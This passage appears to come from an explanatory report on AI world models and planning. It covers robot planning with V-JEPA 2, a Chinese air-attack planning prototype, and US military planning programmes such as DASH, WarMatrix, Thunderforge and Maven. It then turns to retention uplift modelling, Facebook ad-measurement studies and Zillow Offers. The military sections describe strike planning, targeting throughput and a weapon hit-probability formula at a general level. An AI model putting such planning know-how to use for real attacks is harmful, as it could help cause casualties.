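where s is the arm's position, z is the summary of the current camera image, P is the predicted summary after the actions, and z_goal is the summary of the goal photograph. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two summaries. The program samples 800 candidates, sees which come closest to the goal, and samples again around the best ones, for ten rounds. The robot makes one move, takes a new picture and plans again.

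The researchers compared this system with Cosmos, a generative model from Nvidia that they had trained further on the same collection of robot recordings. They ran both on a robot in a laboratory that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials for each task:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
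| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

The difference in speed is convincing, since Cosmos took 15 times as long while considering a tenth as many candidates. The success rates are weaker evidence against generative models in general, because Meta's own team ran the comparison and ten trials are few. The team used the 2025 version of Cosmos, and as far as it knew, this was the first attempt to control a robot with any Cosmos model.

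People had also done much of the planning. Both programs looked only one action ahead. To pick up and place an object, V-JEPA 2 needed a photograph of the final result and photographs of two intermediate stages, with the object first in the gripper and then near its destination. In the convoy example, this would be like telling the program to send scouts and asking it only how to drive them there.

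Tran points out that people can see what a generative model predicts, but they can't interpret an abstract prediction until it is connected to a task. If a generated video showed a convoy driving through a wall, a staff officer could reject the prediction. V-JEPA 2's summary of the same scene would look to the officer like a long list of numbers.

### Joining a learned model to a search

In 1991 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described Dyna, which learned a transition model from experience and used it to generate simulated experience, so that a program could practise without acting in the real world. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Zidan and colleagues explain that it predicts only what matters for planning. It doesn't have to reproduce the board, as long as it can tell which moves lead to good positions.

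This method suits games because a program can easily play millions of them and the score is always clear. In *IFPV*, a paper on military planning, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that systems using it need very many trials and may perform poorly when a new weapon or deployment appears.

Current successors mostly control vehicles and robots. Among the driving systems that Zidan and colleagues describe, LCDrive alternates between proposing a manoeuvre and predicting its result, while FutureX uses its world model only when traffic looks complicated. Other researchers train a single network, called a world-action model, to predict both what will happen and what to do. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds models of this kind on V-JEPA's summaries. Google has tried dividing the work between two models. In an experiment reported in The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time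 AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, the language model Gemini 4 Argon split robot tasks into steps, and Genie 4 simulated them.

A language model can also replace the transition model by describing what happens next, but it may let a truck drive through a minefield or an aircraft fire missiles it has already used. To test how well language models track a changing situation, Huang and colleagues gave them the recent movements of aircraft and air-defence units in a simulator and asked them to predict where the aircraft and units would be later. On a map of 260 by 160 map units, the best of seven general-purpose models was wrong by 0.95 map units on average, and the worst by 18. A model that the researchers had trained on the simulator's records was wrong by only 0.18.

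That model was also a language model, so language models can handle the format. Its advantage was that it had been trained on thousands of examples of how things moved in this simulator. The seven others were all small by current standards, and larger ones might do better.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

Many designs share the name "world model", and Li sorts them by what they produce in an essay for World Labs. A renderer produces images for people to look at, a simulator produces states that people and programs can compute with, and a planner produces actions. For the convoy, a renderer would show the view from the lead truck, a simulator would give each truck's position and remaining fuel after an hour, and a planner would recommend sending scouts. The transition model p(s′ | s, a) acts as the simulator.

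Li classes Genie 3 as a renderer. She considers renderers the most commercially mature and planners the least, since robot demonstrations rarely leave the laboratory or last long. She thinks simulators matter most because both images and the consequences of actions can be derived from an accurate state. World Labs had an interest in this conclusion, as it was selling Marble, which she presents as a first step towards such a simulator. Zhang and colleagues, including Li, are less categorical in a later policy brief. They note that some world-action models learn to plan directly from how scenes change, without a separate simulator.

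A planner in Li's sense does not have to predict consequences. Octo, another system in the V-JEPA 2 experiments, learned to imitate recorded robot movements. Averaged over two laboratories, it picked up and placed a cup in 15% of trials and a box in 10%, compared with 80% and 65% for V-JEPA 2. To understand why a system recommends a route, a buyer therefore needs to know whether the system predicted what would happen on the other routes.

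### Testing a military plan against a simulated opponent

IFPV, a research prototype led by researchers at Zhengzhou University in China, applies the loop to an air attack. Bombers must destroy a command centre surrounded by air defences, while fighters escort them and suppress the defenders' fire. Language models in different roles draft the plan. A "Pathfinder" proposes routes, an "Analyst" estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a "Planner" turns the best options into timed orders for every aircraft. A rule-based program then checks for impossible orders, such as firing more missiles than an aircraft carries, and sends errors back to be fixed.

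The plan then goes into ACTS, a two-dimensional combat simulator. Each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. ACTS calculates a weapon's chance of hitting as

p = p_base × (α + β(1 − d/R)), with α + β = 1

where d is the distance to the target and R is the weapon's maximum range. Beyond R, the chance is zero. If p_base is 80% and α and β are both 0.5 (invented values), a missile hits 80% of the time at point-blank range, 60% at half range and 40% at the limit.

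The opponent uses the language model trained on ACTS records to predict where the important aircraft will go, and directs the defences accordingly. The attackers must follow their orders without replanning, so that the result reflects the plan rather than improvisation. In a real attack, pilots would presumably react to missiles they saw coming.

Huang and colleagues compared IFPV's plans with those that four general-purpose language models wrote. The table gives the share of runs in which the attackers destroyed the command centre, first with sparse defences and then with dense ones:

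| Source of the plan | Sparse defences | Dense defences |
|---|---|---|
| IFPV | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4% | 1% |

The paper's headline results come from a separate test against a simpler opponent without a world model, labelled "No_Brain". Mission success was 86%, a 19.4% improvement over the 72% achieved by a single language model that writes the plan in one step. Operational cost, which measures aircraft losses, fell by 41.7%, from 2.28 to 1.33. Without the Pathfinder, success was 65%, lower than for the single model, so dividing the work among several agents doesn't help by itself.

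The evidence that the world model makes a tougher opponent is mixed. According to the abstract, it raises the suppression rate, the share of runs in which the attack fails, by an average of 31.8% over a traditional opponent with written rules. In the paper's table of eight pairings, however, the average rate is only about 8% higher, at 71.5% against the world model compared with 66.2% against No_Brain.

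In another test, seven of IFPV's own plans all succeeded less often against an opponent with the finished world model than against one without a world model. But an earlier version of the model, trained without extra weight on important aircraft such as bombers, made the opponent worse in some cases, raising one plan's success rate from 62% to 90%. The researchers suspect that decoys had misled the model.

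GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, was an even weaker opponent. Plans succeeded more often against it than against No_Brain in five of six pairings, and equally often in the sixth. Judging by the averages, some of these results appear to rest on as few as three runs. Still, a planner who tested an attack only against GLM-5 might have been far too confident in it. Gemini's plan for sparse defences, for example, succeeded in every run against GLM-5 but in only 48% of runs against the world model.

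Huang and colleagues also ranked seven plans by simulation and compared the ranking with those of human experts and a language model that only read the plans. They conclude that simulation is necessary, but the experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were swapped, and the language model chose the same top plan as the simulator. Plan 7 came last because it supposedly flew into crossfire and failed, yet a Plan 7 has the highest success rate against the world model in another of the paper's tables, 73.3%. Perhaps the two tables number different plans.

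A 62% success rate in ACTS therefore means only that the attackers usually win if weapons hit as often as the formula allows, the battlefield is flat, and the defenders behave like a model trained in the same simulator. A failure can be more informative than a success. A plan that runs out of missiles halfway through needs fixing, whatever planners think of the hit formula. But a plan that wins may have done so only because the opponent missed the plan's weak point or because the rules contain an error.

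The experiments vary the opponent and the density of the defences but keep the weapons' parameters fixed. Different hit rates could change which plan performs best, as a worse detour did for the convoy.

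## How do armed forces use these models?

Every headquarters has a procedure for turning an order into a plan, and armed forces are adding AI to it one step at a time. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, analysing them through wargames and simulations, and making the decision. The staff compare the courses of action after analysing them and before the decision.

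In the programmes with the most public detail, AI mainly sorts data and drafts plans, while rule-based simulators still predict most of the results. Secrecy limits how far outsiders can check this. Even Park, who works for South Korea's defence ministry, and Kim, who works for the country's defence research agency, write that secrecy makes it difficult to assess how mature these systems are.

### From an order to a decision

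Suppose a headquarters receives an order to cut the enemy's deliveries across the river, now 600 tonnes a day, by at least a third for a week.

In mission analysis, the staff work out what the order requires, which aircraft and troops they have, and what the enemy could do in response. A classifier can find trucks and bridges in photographs, and a language model can extract the deadlines and restrictions from a long order. Neither task requires predicting what a strike would achieve. But the staff must also estimate the enemy's likely courses of action, and Park and colleagues warn that a plan built on a wrong estimate may fail and expose soldiers to greater risk.

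An estimate based on the enemy's habits is a passive forecast, which may stop working once the bridge is gone. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, points out that past experience can't show when an opponent will do something unconventional. The paper's examples are Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion in February 2022.

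Next, the staff draft several courses of action, such as the bridge plan (bomb the bridge, then attack the queue at the ford) and the depot plan (bomb the depot instead). Language models suit this step because a plan is largely text describing who goes where, when, and with what. COA-GPT, which Gallitelli uses as his case study, was an early experimental system for generating courses of action.

A fluent draft plan can depend on predictions that nobody has examined. For example, "Attack the queue at the ford" assumes that there will be a queue. A rule-based program can reject a plan that sends a bomber farther than its fuel allows, but passing that check only means that the headquarters could carry out the plan, not that the plan would work.

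Wargaming is the step that needs a planning model. AI can choose the enemy's response, such as sending for pontoons, or compute how many tonnes get across as a result. A program may be good at one and bad at the other. "AI-enabled wargaming" can also refer to much more modest uses, such as transcribing the players' discussions.

The staff then compare the predicted results. Say the bridge plan would leave the enemy 250 tonnes a day and cost four aircraft, while the depot plan would leave 350 tonnes and cost one (the figures are invented). If the commander would let 20 more tonnes a day through to save one aircraft, the total costs are:

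bridge plan: 250 + 4 × 20 = 330

depot plan: 350 + 1 × 20 = 370

The bridge plan is better until the exchange rate reaches 100/3, or about 33 tonnes per aircraft. At 50 tonnes per aircraft, the totals are 450 and 400, and the depot plan is better. Any program that ranks these plans by a single score needs such a rate, and a commander who hasn't seen it can't know why one plan came first.

Planners can also choose a bad measure of progress. Gallitelli gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara tracked progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated the figure to please their superiors, and even an accurate count wouldn't have measured the Viet Cong's determination. According to a historical study he cites, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. He also retells a story, which he calls apocryphal,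 that Pentagon officials in 1967 entered the numbers of ships, tanks and guns into a computer to find out when they would win, and got the result that they had won in 1965.

The commander makes the decision, but only among the options they are shown. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI systems shape judgement by filtering the data and the set of options that look feasible. If a program drafts 300 plans and displays the five it ranks highest, it rules out the other 295 before the commander chooses.

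### Maven and the operation against Iran

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, which began as a tool for finding and sorting objects in data. Park and colleagues cite reports that the military has integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, into Maven to help analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets.

A ranked list of targets can be mistaken for a plan even though it doesn't predict what destroying them would achieve. If Maven ranked a bridge near the top because many trucks use it, the staff still wouldn't know whether destroying it would stop supplies from getting through.

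According to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the Pentagon has not said exactly how it uses AI in the 2026 American operation against Iran. Unnamed sources said that AI programs, including Anthropic's, were likely part of the operation, but the article later states as fact that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's products in Iran. By then, the Pentagon had ordered their removal within six months, after a dispute over who should set limits on their military use.

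An unnamed source described as directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities said Claude was mainly used to sift intelligence reports, combine patterns and summarise findings, and that people still ran the targeting process. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that it might need less than four hours to prepare the next strike. CBS could not verify whether the military had used Claude in a 28 February strike that hit a girls' school. The United States was likely responsible for that strike.

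Simulation comes up only in a general remark by former Pentagon officials that AI can help the military play out scenarios to reduce casualties and choose weapons. None of this shows that anyone used AI to simulate the consequences of a strike or campaign plan against Iran. Park and colleagues also mention experiments in which language models played out scenarios from the Iran–Israel conflict, but describe them as research.

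### What the Air Force measured in Las Vegas

Some of the most specific public figures on machine-made plans come from a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The 805th Combat Training Squadron, also called the Shadow Operations Center – Nellis, hosted these prototype trials in Las Vegas in 2025. The Air Force planned another series for 2026.

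The second experiment, DASH 2, is the best documented. Seven teams, six from industry and one from the military, had two weeks to watch crews work without AI and then build tools to help the crews choose the best available weapon system for each target. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by people with and without the tools.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people alone. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software's accuracy was reportedly "on par with human performance".

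Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, told DefenseScoop that about 70% of one vendor's recommendations were viable and valid. He estimated that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the tools about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of their plans were workable. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, and it takes an expert to notice them. General Claude expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, although he thought developers could reduce the errors if they had more than two weeks.

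Checking takes up much of the time saved. If an officer needs one minute to check either kind of plan, a human plan takes about 6 minutes 20 seconds in total and a machine plan about one minute, so the machine's speed advantage shrinks from 400-fold to about sixfold. Checking all 300 solutions to a single problem would take five hours.

DASH 3 gave the teams a broader task. Officers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used the tools to plan sequences of actions, such as long-range strikes or moving aircraft to other bases. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the results for the Air Force. The table puts them beside those of DASH 2:

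| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: quality | No figure given | "On par" with people; about 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3: speed | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The human score in DASH 3 suggests that trained crews can be wrong about half the time. A tool "on par" with them may be wrong that often too, although the tasks were different.

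The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% is for typical human performance. Henley gives no figures for the other tools and doesn't say how many plans the judges examined. The top score in a group also tends to overstate how good that tool is. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 90% on average through luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but a buyer would want to know what the average tool scored.

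Weather was again a difficulty because the simulation could not fully represent it. People introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools had overcome the kind of error that Claude described. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but hallucinations are a separate problem from errors that arise when a real sensor is used in the wrong weather.

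One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more. She described some of their plans as "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. That seems a fair description of what DASH tested, since a plan counted as viable if a crew could carry it out and it made tactical sense. The published scores don't measure how often such plans would have defeated an enemy who reacted to them.

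### WarMatrix

The US Air Force is testing WarMatrix, a system meant to combine planning, wargaming and simulation. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) reports a speech by Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, about the method WarMatrix is supposed to improve on. He said that a wargame takes six months to a year to prepare and can take weeks to play. After each move, people sit around a table and decide who won and what forces are left. Lawhead called the result a "'Monte Carlo' of one". A Monte Carlo simulation uses many random runs to estimate the range of possible outcomes, which a single run can't show.

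The Air Force first used WarMatrix in GE 26, a two-week wargame in Virginia that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part, and they played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the imagined war. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) calls the event an "initial operating concept test".

Officials have described the adjudication in different ways. In January, Lawhead said that the system could do it "instead of humans". After GE 26, the Air Force said that human judgement remained central and that simulations informed the adjudication. The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* slides claim that "100%" of engagements are adjudicated and that AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, generates the outcomes. Perhaps AFSIM calculates whether a missile hits a ship, while people decide what the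 ship's loss means for the campaign.

The predictions in WarMatrix come from AFSIM, an established simulator, and others like it. The Air Force uses AI for other tasks. In the slides, it assigns research, planning and analysis to language models. To generate courses of action, it lists game theory and reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that score well. Users can state a commander's intent in ordinary language, and the software checks whether the resulting orders are physically feasible. The roadmap still lists AI-generated courses of action as development work.

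The Air Force also claims in the slides that more than 150 users, probably the participants in GE 26, demonstrated a cut of 70% to 80% in the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans. The slides contain no method for the comparison. The baseline is also uncertain, since the old process took 12 to 18 months according to the slides, while Lawhead put preparation alone at six to 12. A cut of 75% would leave six weeks of work if the process used to take six months, but four and a half months if it took 18. Either would be a real saving of time, but it wouldn't make the simulated results more accurate.

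In August 2026 the software company Code Metal announced an $80 million agreement to develop WarMatrix further. The company promises that the work will let users develop and evaluate courses of action "in hours rather than months", according to Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract*. The Air Force planned a first software release for winter 2026 and a second for spring 2027.

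In a request for information dated 23 November, *RFI* (2025), the U.S. Air Force asked companies for simulations in which "every entity" is an autonomous agent that reacts to events. Every truck, ship and headquarters would be a small program with its own behaviour. If jamming delayed an order, a fuel convoy might leave late and aircraft might miss their take-off time, even though nobody wrote a rule linking jamming to missed take-offs.

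The Air Force wanted tens of thousands of these entities and speeds of up to 10,000 times real time. It also wanted the program to pause at turning points and show commanders a summary of "millions of possible branches". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reports the 10,000 figure as the number of simulations for every decision, but the request gives it as a speed.

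A 30-day campaign at 10,000 times real time would take about 4.3 minutes to simulate. One million campaigns, run one after another, would take more than eight years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would take about seven hours, which could be practical for a planning staff but is too slow to run during a pause in a game. Developers could save time by simulating only the days after each turning point, or by simplifying the agents. Simpler agents would lack some of the realism the Air Force asked for.

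So far the Air Force has only described what it wants. In April 2026 it told companies that it did not intend to invite formal proposals for the time being.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's Studies and Analysis division, described some of the remaining difficulties on 30 November 2026. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports him as saying that the fog of war, the uncertainty in which commanders have to act, is not something "we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces. Niewood suggested that "SI" might help by providing personas of commanders and operators. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and doesn't imply that the software is more capable than people.)

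Niewood also said that the Air Force plans to use the same tools for the American side and the enemy. This is efficient, but an error in a shared simulator could mislead both sides. If the simulator overrates an American missile, the American planner will rely on the missile too much and the simulated enemy will be too cautious about it, so the game may never reveal the mistake.

Modeling an enemy realistically also requires evidence about how that enemy fights. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, noted at the same event that China has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. Niewood agreed that opponents may think differently and said the Air Force was working with intelligence agencies on the problem.

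### Thunderforge and an AI opponent

Thunderforge, which is also being tested, is a planning project for the headquarters that each direct American forces across a whole region. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would combine Scale AI's software with a Microsoft language model and the Lattice platform from the defence company Anduril. The commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive it first.

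The design covers most of the planning process. According to Defense One (2025), the Defense Innovation Unit wanted language models, AI-driven simulations and wargames with interactive agents to support tasks such as developing campaigns and allocating resources across a region. A language model can help draft a campaign plan without simulations or wargames, but the headquarters would need some way to predict the plan's results to compare it with an alternative.

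Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the Indo-Pacific Command was about to use its work on Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said it was the first time they had used online AI tools for this.

Scale AI's own account suggests that the simulations were less advanced than the drafting tools. Ten months after the contract, in a January post on the company's blog titled *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote that AI agents "will be designed to run" thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test plans. They complained that the military takes two years to write plans that are often obsolete by the time they are printed, and they wanted commanders to direct the machines' work instead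 of reviewing every item. They were selling a replacement for that process, and their proposal is hard to reconcile with Claude's advice after DASH 2 that people should check that every plan would work.

In the Mindgame Tournament, an AI plays the enemy. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that the US Marine Corps announced the tournament in October 2026 and scheduled it to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Members of the armed forces, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play online against an AI made by Strategy Robot. The scenarios include drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups.

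According to the Marine Corps, the AI generates and evaluates courses of action, predicts its opponent's actions and adapts during the game rather than following a script. Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame, determines the results of the AI's moves. After a game, players can discuss their decisions with a language model that has access to the game data.

The players are competing for unspecified prizes, so the tournament should be a harder test than a demonstration with friendly crews. If the AI beats most of them, that will show it can find strong plans under Command's rules. It won't show that the AI acts like a real commander or that Command's missiles behave like real ones.

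Two other American projects were at the announcement stage. In October 2025 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory announced plans to open a "GenWar Lab" in 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the lab will use AI, including language models, to support wargames and tabletop exercises. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy includes a simulation project called Ender's Foundry.

### Outside the United States

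The British Army has ordered a large AI simulation system for training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The UK's £2bn AI 'Combat Laboratory' for the British Army* that the Ministry of Defence signed a 15-year contract in July with a consortium led by Raytheon UK. The platform is meant to train up to 60,000 soldiers a year, in exercises with 100 to 50,000 participants.

A training simulator can be useful without predicting accurately. Officers may learn to deal with a lost bridge even if the simulator gets the depth of the ford wrong, because the exercise teaches them how to respond to bad news. A headquarters that used the same simulator to choose between the bridge and the depot would need the correct depth. If the British Army later wants to use its exercise data for planning, it will have to test the simulator again for that purpose.

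NATO members are also taking part in each other's experiments, as Canadian and British officers did in DASH 3. Their participation gives allies some influence over the tools, though it doesn't mean NATO has adopted them.

In South Korea, Park and colleagues have proposed an AI architecture for the whole process, from studying the battlefield to assessing the operation afterwards. They have published a design but no test of a working system. It would combine written rules, which officers can inspect, with learned models, which adapt better but are harder to explain. One reason for automating the work is that armed forces are shrinking while the areas they have to cover are growing. Proposed uses include forecasting chemical or nuclear contamination so that decontamination stations are ready in advance. Preparing the stations doesn't change where the contamination spreads, but a forecast used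 to choose where to attack has to account for the enemy's response.

IFPV, a prototype air-attack planner from Zhengzhou University in China, covers more of the process because it both drafts plans and tests them against a simulated opponent. This testing is closer to predicting a plan's consequences than anything DASH is known to have measured. Tadross and Jonker warn that China is already reorganising its forces around "command brains", but Scale AI benefits when American officials believe they are falling behind. IFPV was built for a small simulated battle, and a headquarters would need a good deal more to plan a real one.

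## How do businesses and public agencies use these models?

Armies can rarely run randomised trials, but a company can test whether a discount keeps customers by sending it to a random half of them and counting how many in each half leave. Businesses therefore have some of the best data available on the effects of their own actions, and they can sometimes check cheaper methods against an experiment. Public agencies have detailed records on millions of people, but they often cannot or will not allocate help by lottery.

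### Whom will the offer change?

Many companies train a model on past records to predict which customers are about to leave, known as churn, and then send an offer to those at highest risk. The model makes a passive forecast, so it doesn't predict how the offer will affect them.

Uplift modelling estimates that effect for each kind of customer:

uplift = P(leave | do(no offer), x) − P(leave | do(offer), x)

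where x is whatever the company knows about the customer, such as how long they have subscribed. Here is an invented example with 1,000 customers in each group:

| Group | Leave without offer | Leave with offer | Customers kept by 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already comparing rivals | 60% | 58% | 20 |
| Undecided | 20% | 10% | 100 |
| Forgot they subscribe | 5% | 8% | −30 |

Suppose a company can afford to send 1,000 offers to keep subscribers from leaving. If it chooses recipients with a churn model, which predicts who is likely to cancel, it will send all the offers to people who are comparing rivals and keep 20 customers. If it uses an uplift model, which predicts whose decision an offer would change, it will send them to undecided customers and keep 100. Sending offers to people who have forgotten their subscription reminds some of them to cancel it.

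To estimate uplift, the company first runs a pilot that gives the offer to randomly chosen customers. A program then searches the results for groups that responded differently. One common method builds many decision trees, which split customers repeatedly by characteristics such as age or past spending. In an uplift tree, the splits are chosen to separate customers the offer affected a lot from those it affected little, rather than leavers from stayers, as in a tree that predicts churn.

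Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two field experiments to test ways of choosing which customers should get an offer. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit. Because the offers were assigned at random, any group that a rule would have picked includes some people who got the offer and some who didn't. Comparing them shows what the rule would have achieved, so she didn't need a separate campaign to test each rule.

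Choosing customers for a retention offer by how much the offer would influence them, instead of by their risk of leaving, reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

An offer can backfire even when it would save the customer money. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher ran an experiment in which a phone company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of the treatment group left, compared with 6% of the control group. The recommendation may have broken customers' habit of staying, or drawn their attention to how they had been using the service. The company could not have predicted the increase in departures with a churn model.

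An offer's effect on churn is only part of the objective, because some customers bring in more money than others. An offer that keeps 10% of a group from leaving is worth $5 per customer in the group if each brings in $50, but one that keeps only 4% from leaving is worth $8 if each brings in $200. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by how much the offer would change profit, after subtracting its cost. In two field experiments, this made campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did.

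Pilots cost money too, and firms can waste it on testing customers for whom the answer is obvious. Chen, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Policy-Aware Sampling*, criticise the usual practice of sampling everybody equally, because it aims for accurate estimates rather than profitable decisions. They argue that firms should consider profits when choosing whom to test. A pilot also tests only one message at one time, so a firm that tested a single email in December can't separate the influence of the customer, the design of the campaign and its timing. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) combine many experiments to separate these influences.

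### What Facebook's experiments revealed about ordinary records

Many advertisers don't experiment, often because they don't want to withhold an ad from possible buyers. Their analysts instead compare people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, measured how well this works on Facebook. (Moakler works for Meta, Facebook's owner.)

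The study used 663 American advertising experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and involved about 7.3 million users. Facebook randomly split each advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. When a control user was about to see the ad, Facebook instead showed the ad that would have run without the campaign. The difference in behaviour between the groups shows the campaign's effect.

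The researchers then ignored the control groups, as if each advertiser had run an ordinary campaign. In the median test group, 77% of users had seen the ad. The researchers used those who hadn't as the comparison group. These users may have missed the ad because they rarely opened Facebook or because a rival advertiser won the space.

The researchers tried two methods to make the comparison fair. Propensity score matching estimates how likely each user was to see the ad, sorts users into 100 bands of similar probability, and compares exposed with unexposed users within each band. Double machine learning predicts how likely each user is to see the ad and to buy, removes the predictable part of both, and looks for a relationship in what is left. Both methods used deep neural networks and more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier dealings with the advertiser,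 and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

The results are in terms of lift. A lift of 5% means that 105 exposed users bought something for every 100 who would have bought it anyway. The table gives medians:

| Outcome | True lift (experiment) | Double machine learning | Matching | Error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
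| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

The last column is the median size of the individual errors. It is larger than the gap between the medians because some estimates were too high and others too low. Gordon and colleagues published slightly different final figures in 2023, with errors of 115, 107 and 62 points.

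These errors are big enough to reverse a decision. If an ad has to raise sales by 10% to pay for itself, the median campaign in the last row loses money, but double machine learning would make it look highly profitable.

Adjusting with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the truth than a raw comparison did about four times in five. In roughly three quarters of cases, though, the adjusted estimate still differed from the experiment's by more than chance would explain.

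Over 5,000 features were not enough because of how Facebook chooses whom to show an ad. It holds an auction for each available ad space, and the winner depends on the advertisers' bids, the quality of the ads, and the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants. Facebook updates that probability continuously, so the system keeps directing ads to people who are likely to buy anyway. For example, someone who decides on a Wednesday to take up running and starts looking at shoes becomes more likely to see a shoe ad and more likely to buy a pair, whether or not the ad influences her. Most of the features in the study dated from the Sunday before the campaign, so they would not reflect her decision.

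To correct for this, an analyst would need the information the system had at every auction, including who else was bidding. Facebook probably holds billions of auctions a day, and platforms don't usually keep such records. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the models. They expect advertisers and outside measurement firms to do no better, since few of them have data this rich.

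Advertising may be an unusually hard case, because ad auctions are designed to find likely buyers. An agency that assigns help by a simple written rule, and records everything the rule uses, should be easier to study. But an analyst with 40 columns of data about a government programme, or a dozen about a military one, has reason to worry about what the data leave out.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, used to buy houses from their owners, repair them and resell them within months. To make an offer, it had to predict what a house would sell for after the repairs. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing this business, Zillow Offers, and wrote down the value of houses it had paid more for than it now expected to get. The company said that house prices had proved too hard to forecast.

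A firm can also lose money if the whole market cools between purchase and resale, because every forecast made beforehand will be too high. This can happen even to a firm that buys a single house.

A buyer can also lose money with a forecast that is right on average. Suppose a hundred houses are each worth $300,000, and the model values half of them at $280,000 and half at $320,000. Its average error is zero. The buyer offers the model's valuation for each house, and the owners, who know roughly what their houses are worth, accept only the high offers. The buyer gets fifty houses and overpays by $20,000 on each. Testing the model's average error on all hundred houses would not reveal the problem, because the buyer gets only the houses that the model overvalued.

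A firm that buys many houses in one neighbourhood may also push up the sale prices used to train its own model. If it then sells them all at about the same time, it may push prices down again.

Zillow's write-down is a single total, so it can't show how much the market forecast, the owners' choices and the company's own trading each contributed. Zillow's internal records might show this. If the model overvalued the houses whose owners refused an offer just as much as the ones Zillow bought, the market forecast was at fault. A larger error on the houses it bought would point to the owners' choices, and a larger error in neighbourhoods where it bought heavily would suggest that its own trading had moved prices. The company's explanation covers only the market forecast, and the case doesn't prove that better forecasting would have saved the business.

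### A world model for a subscription company

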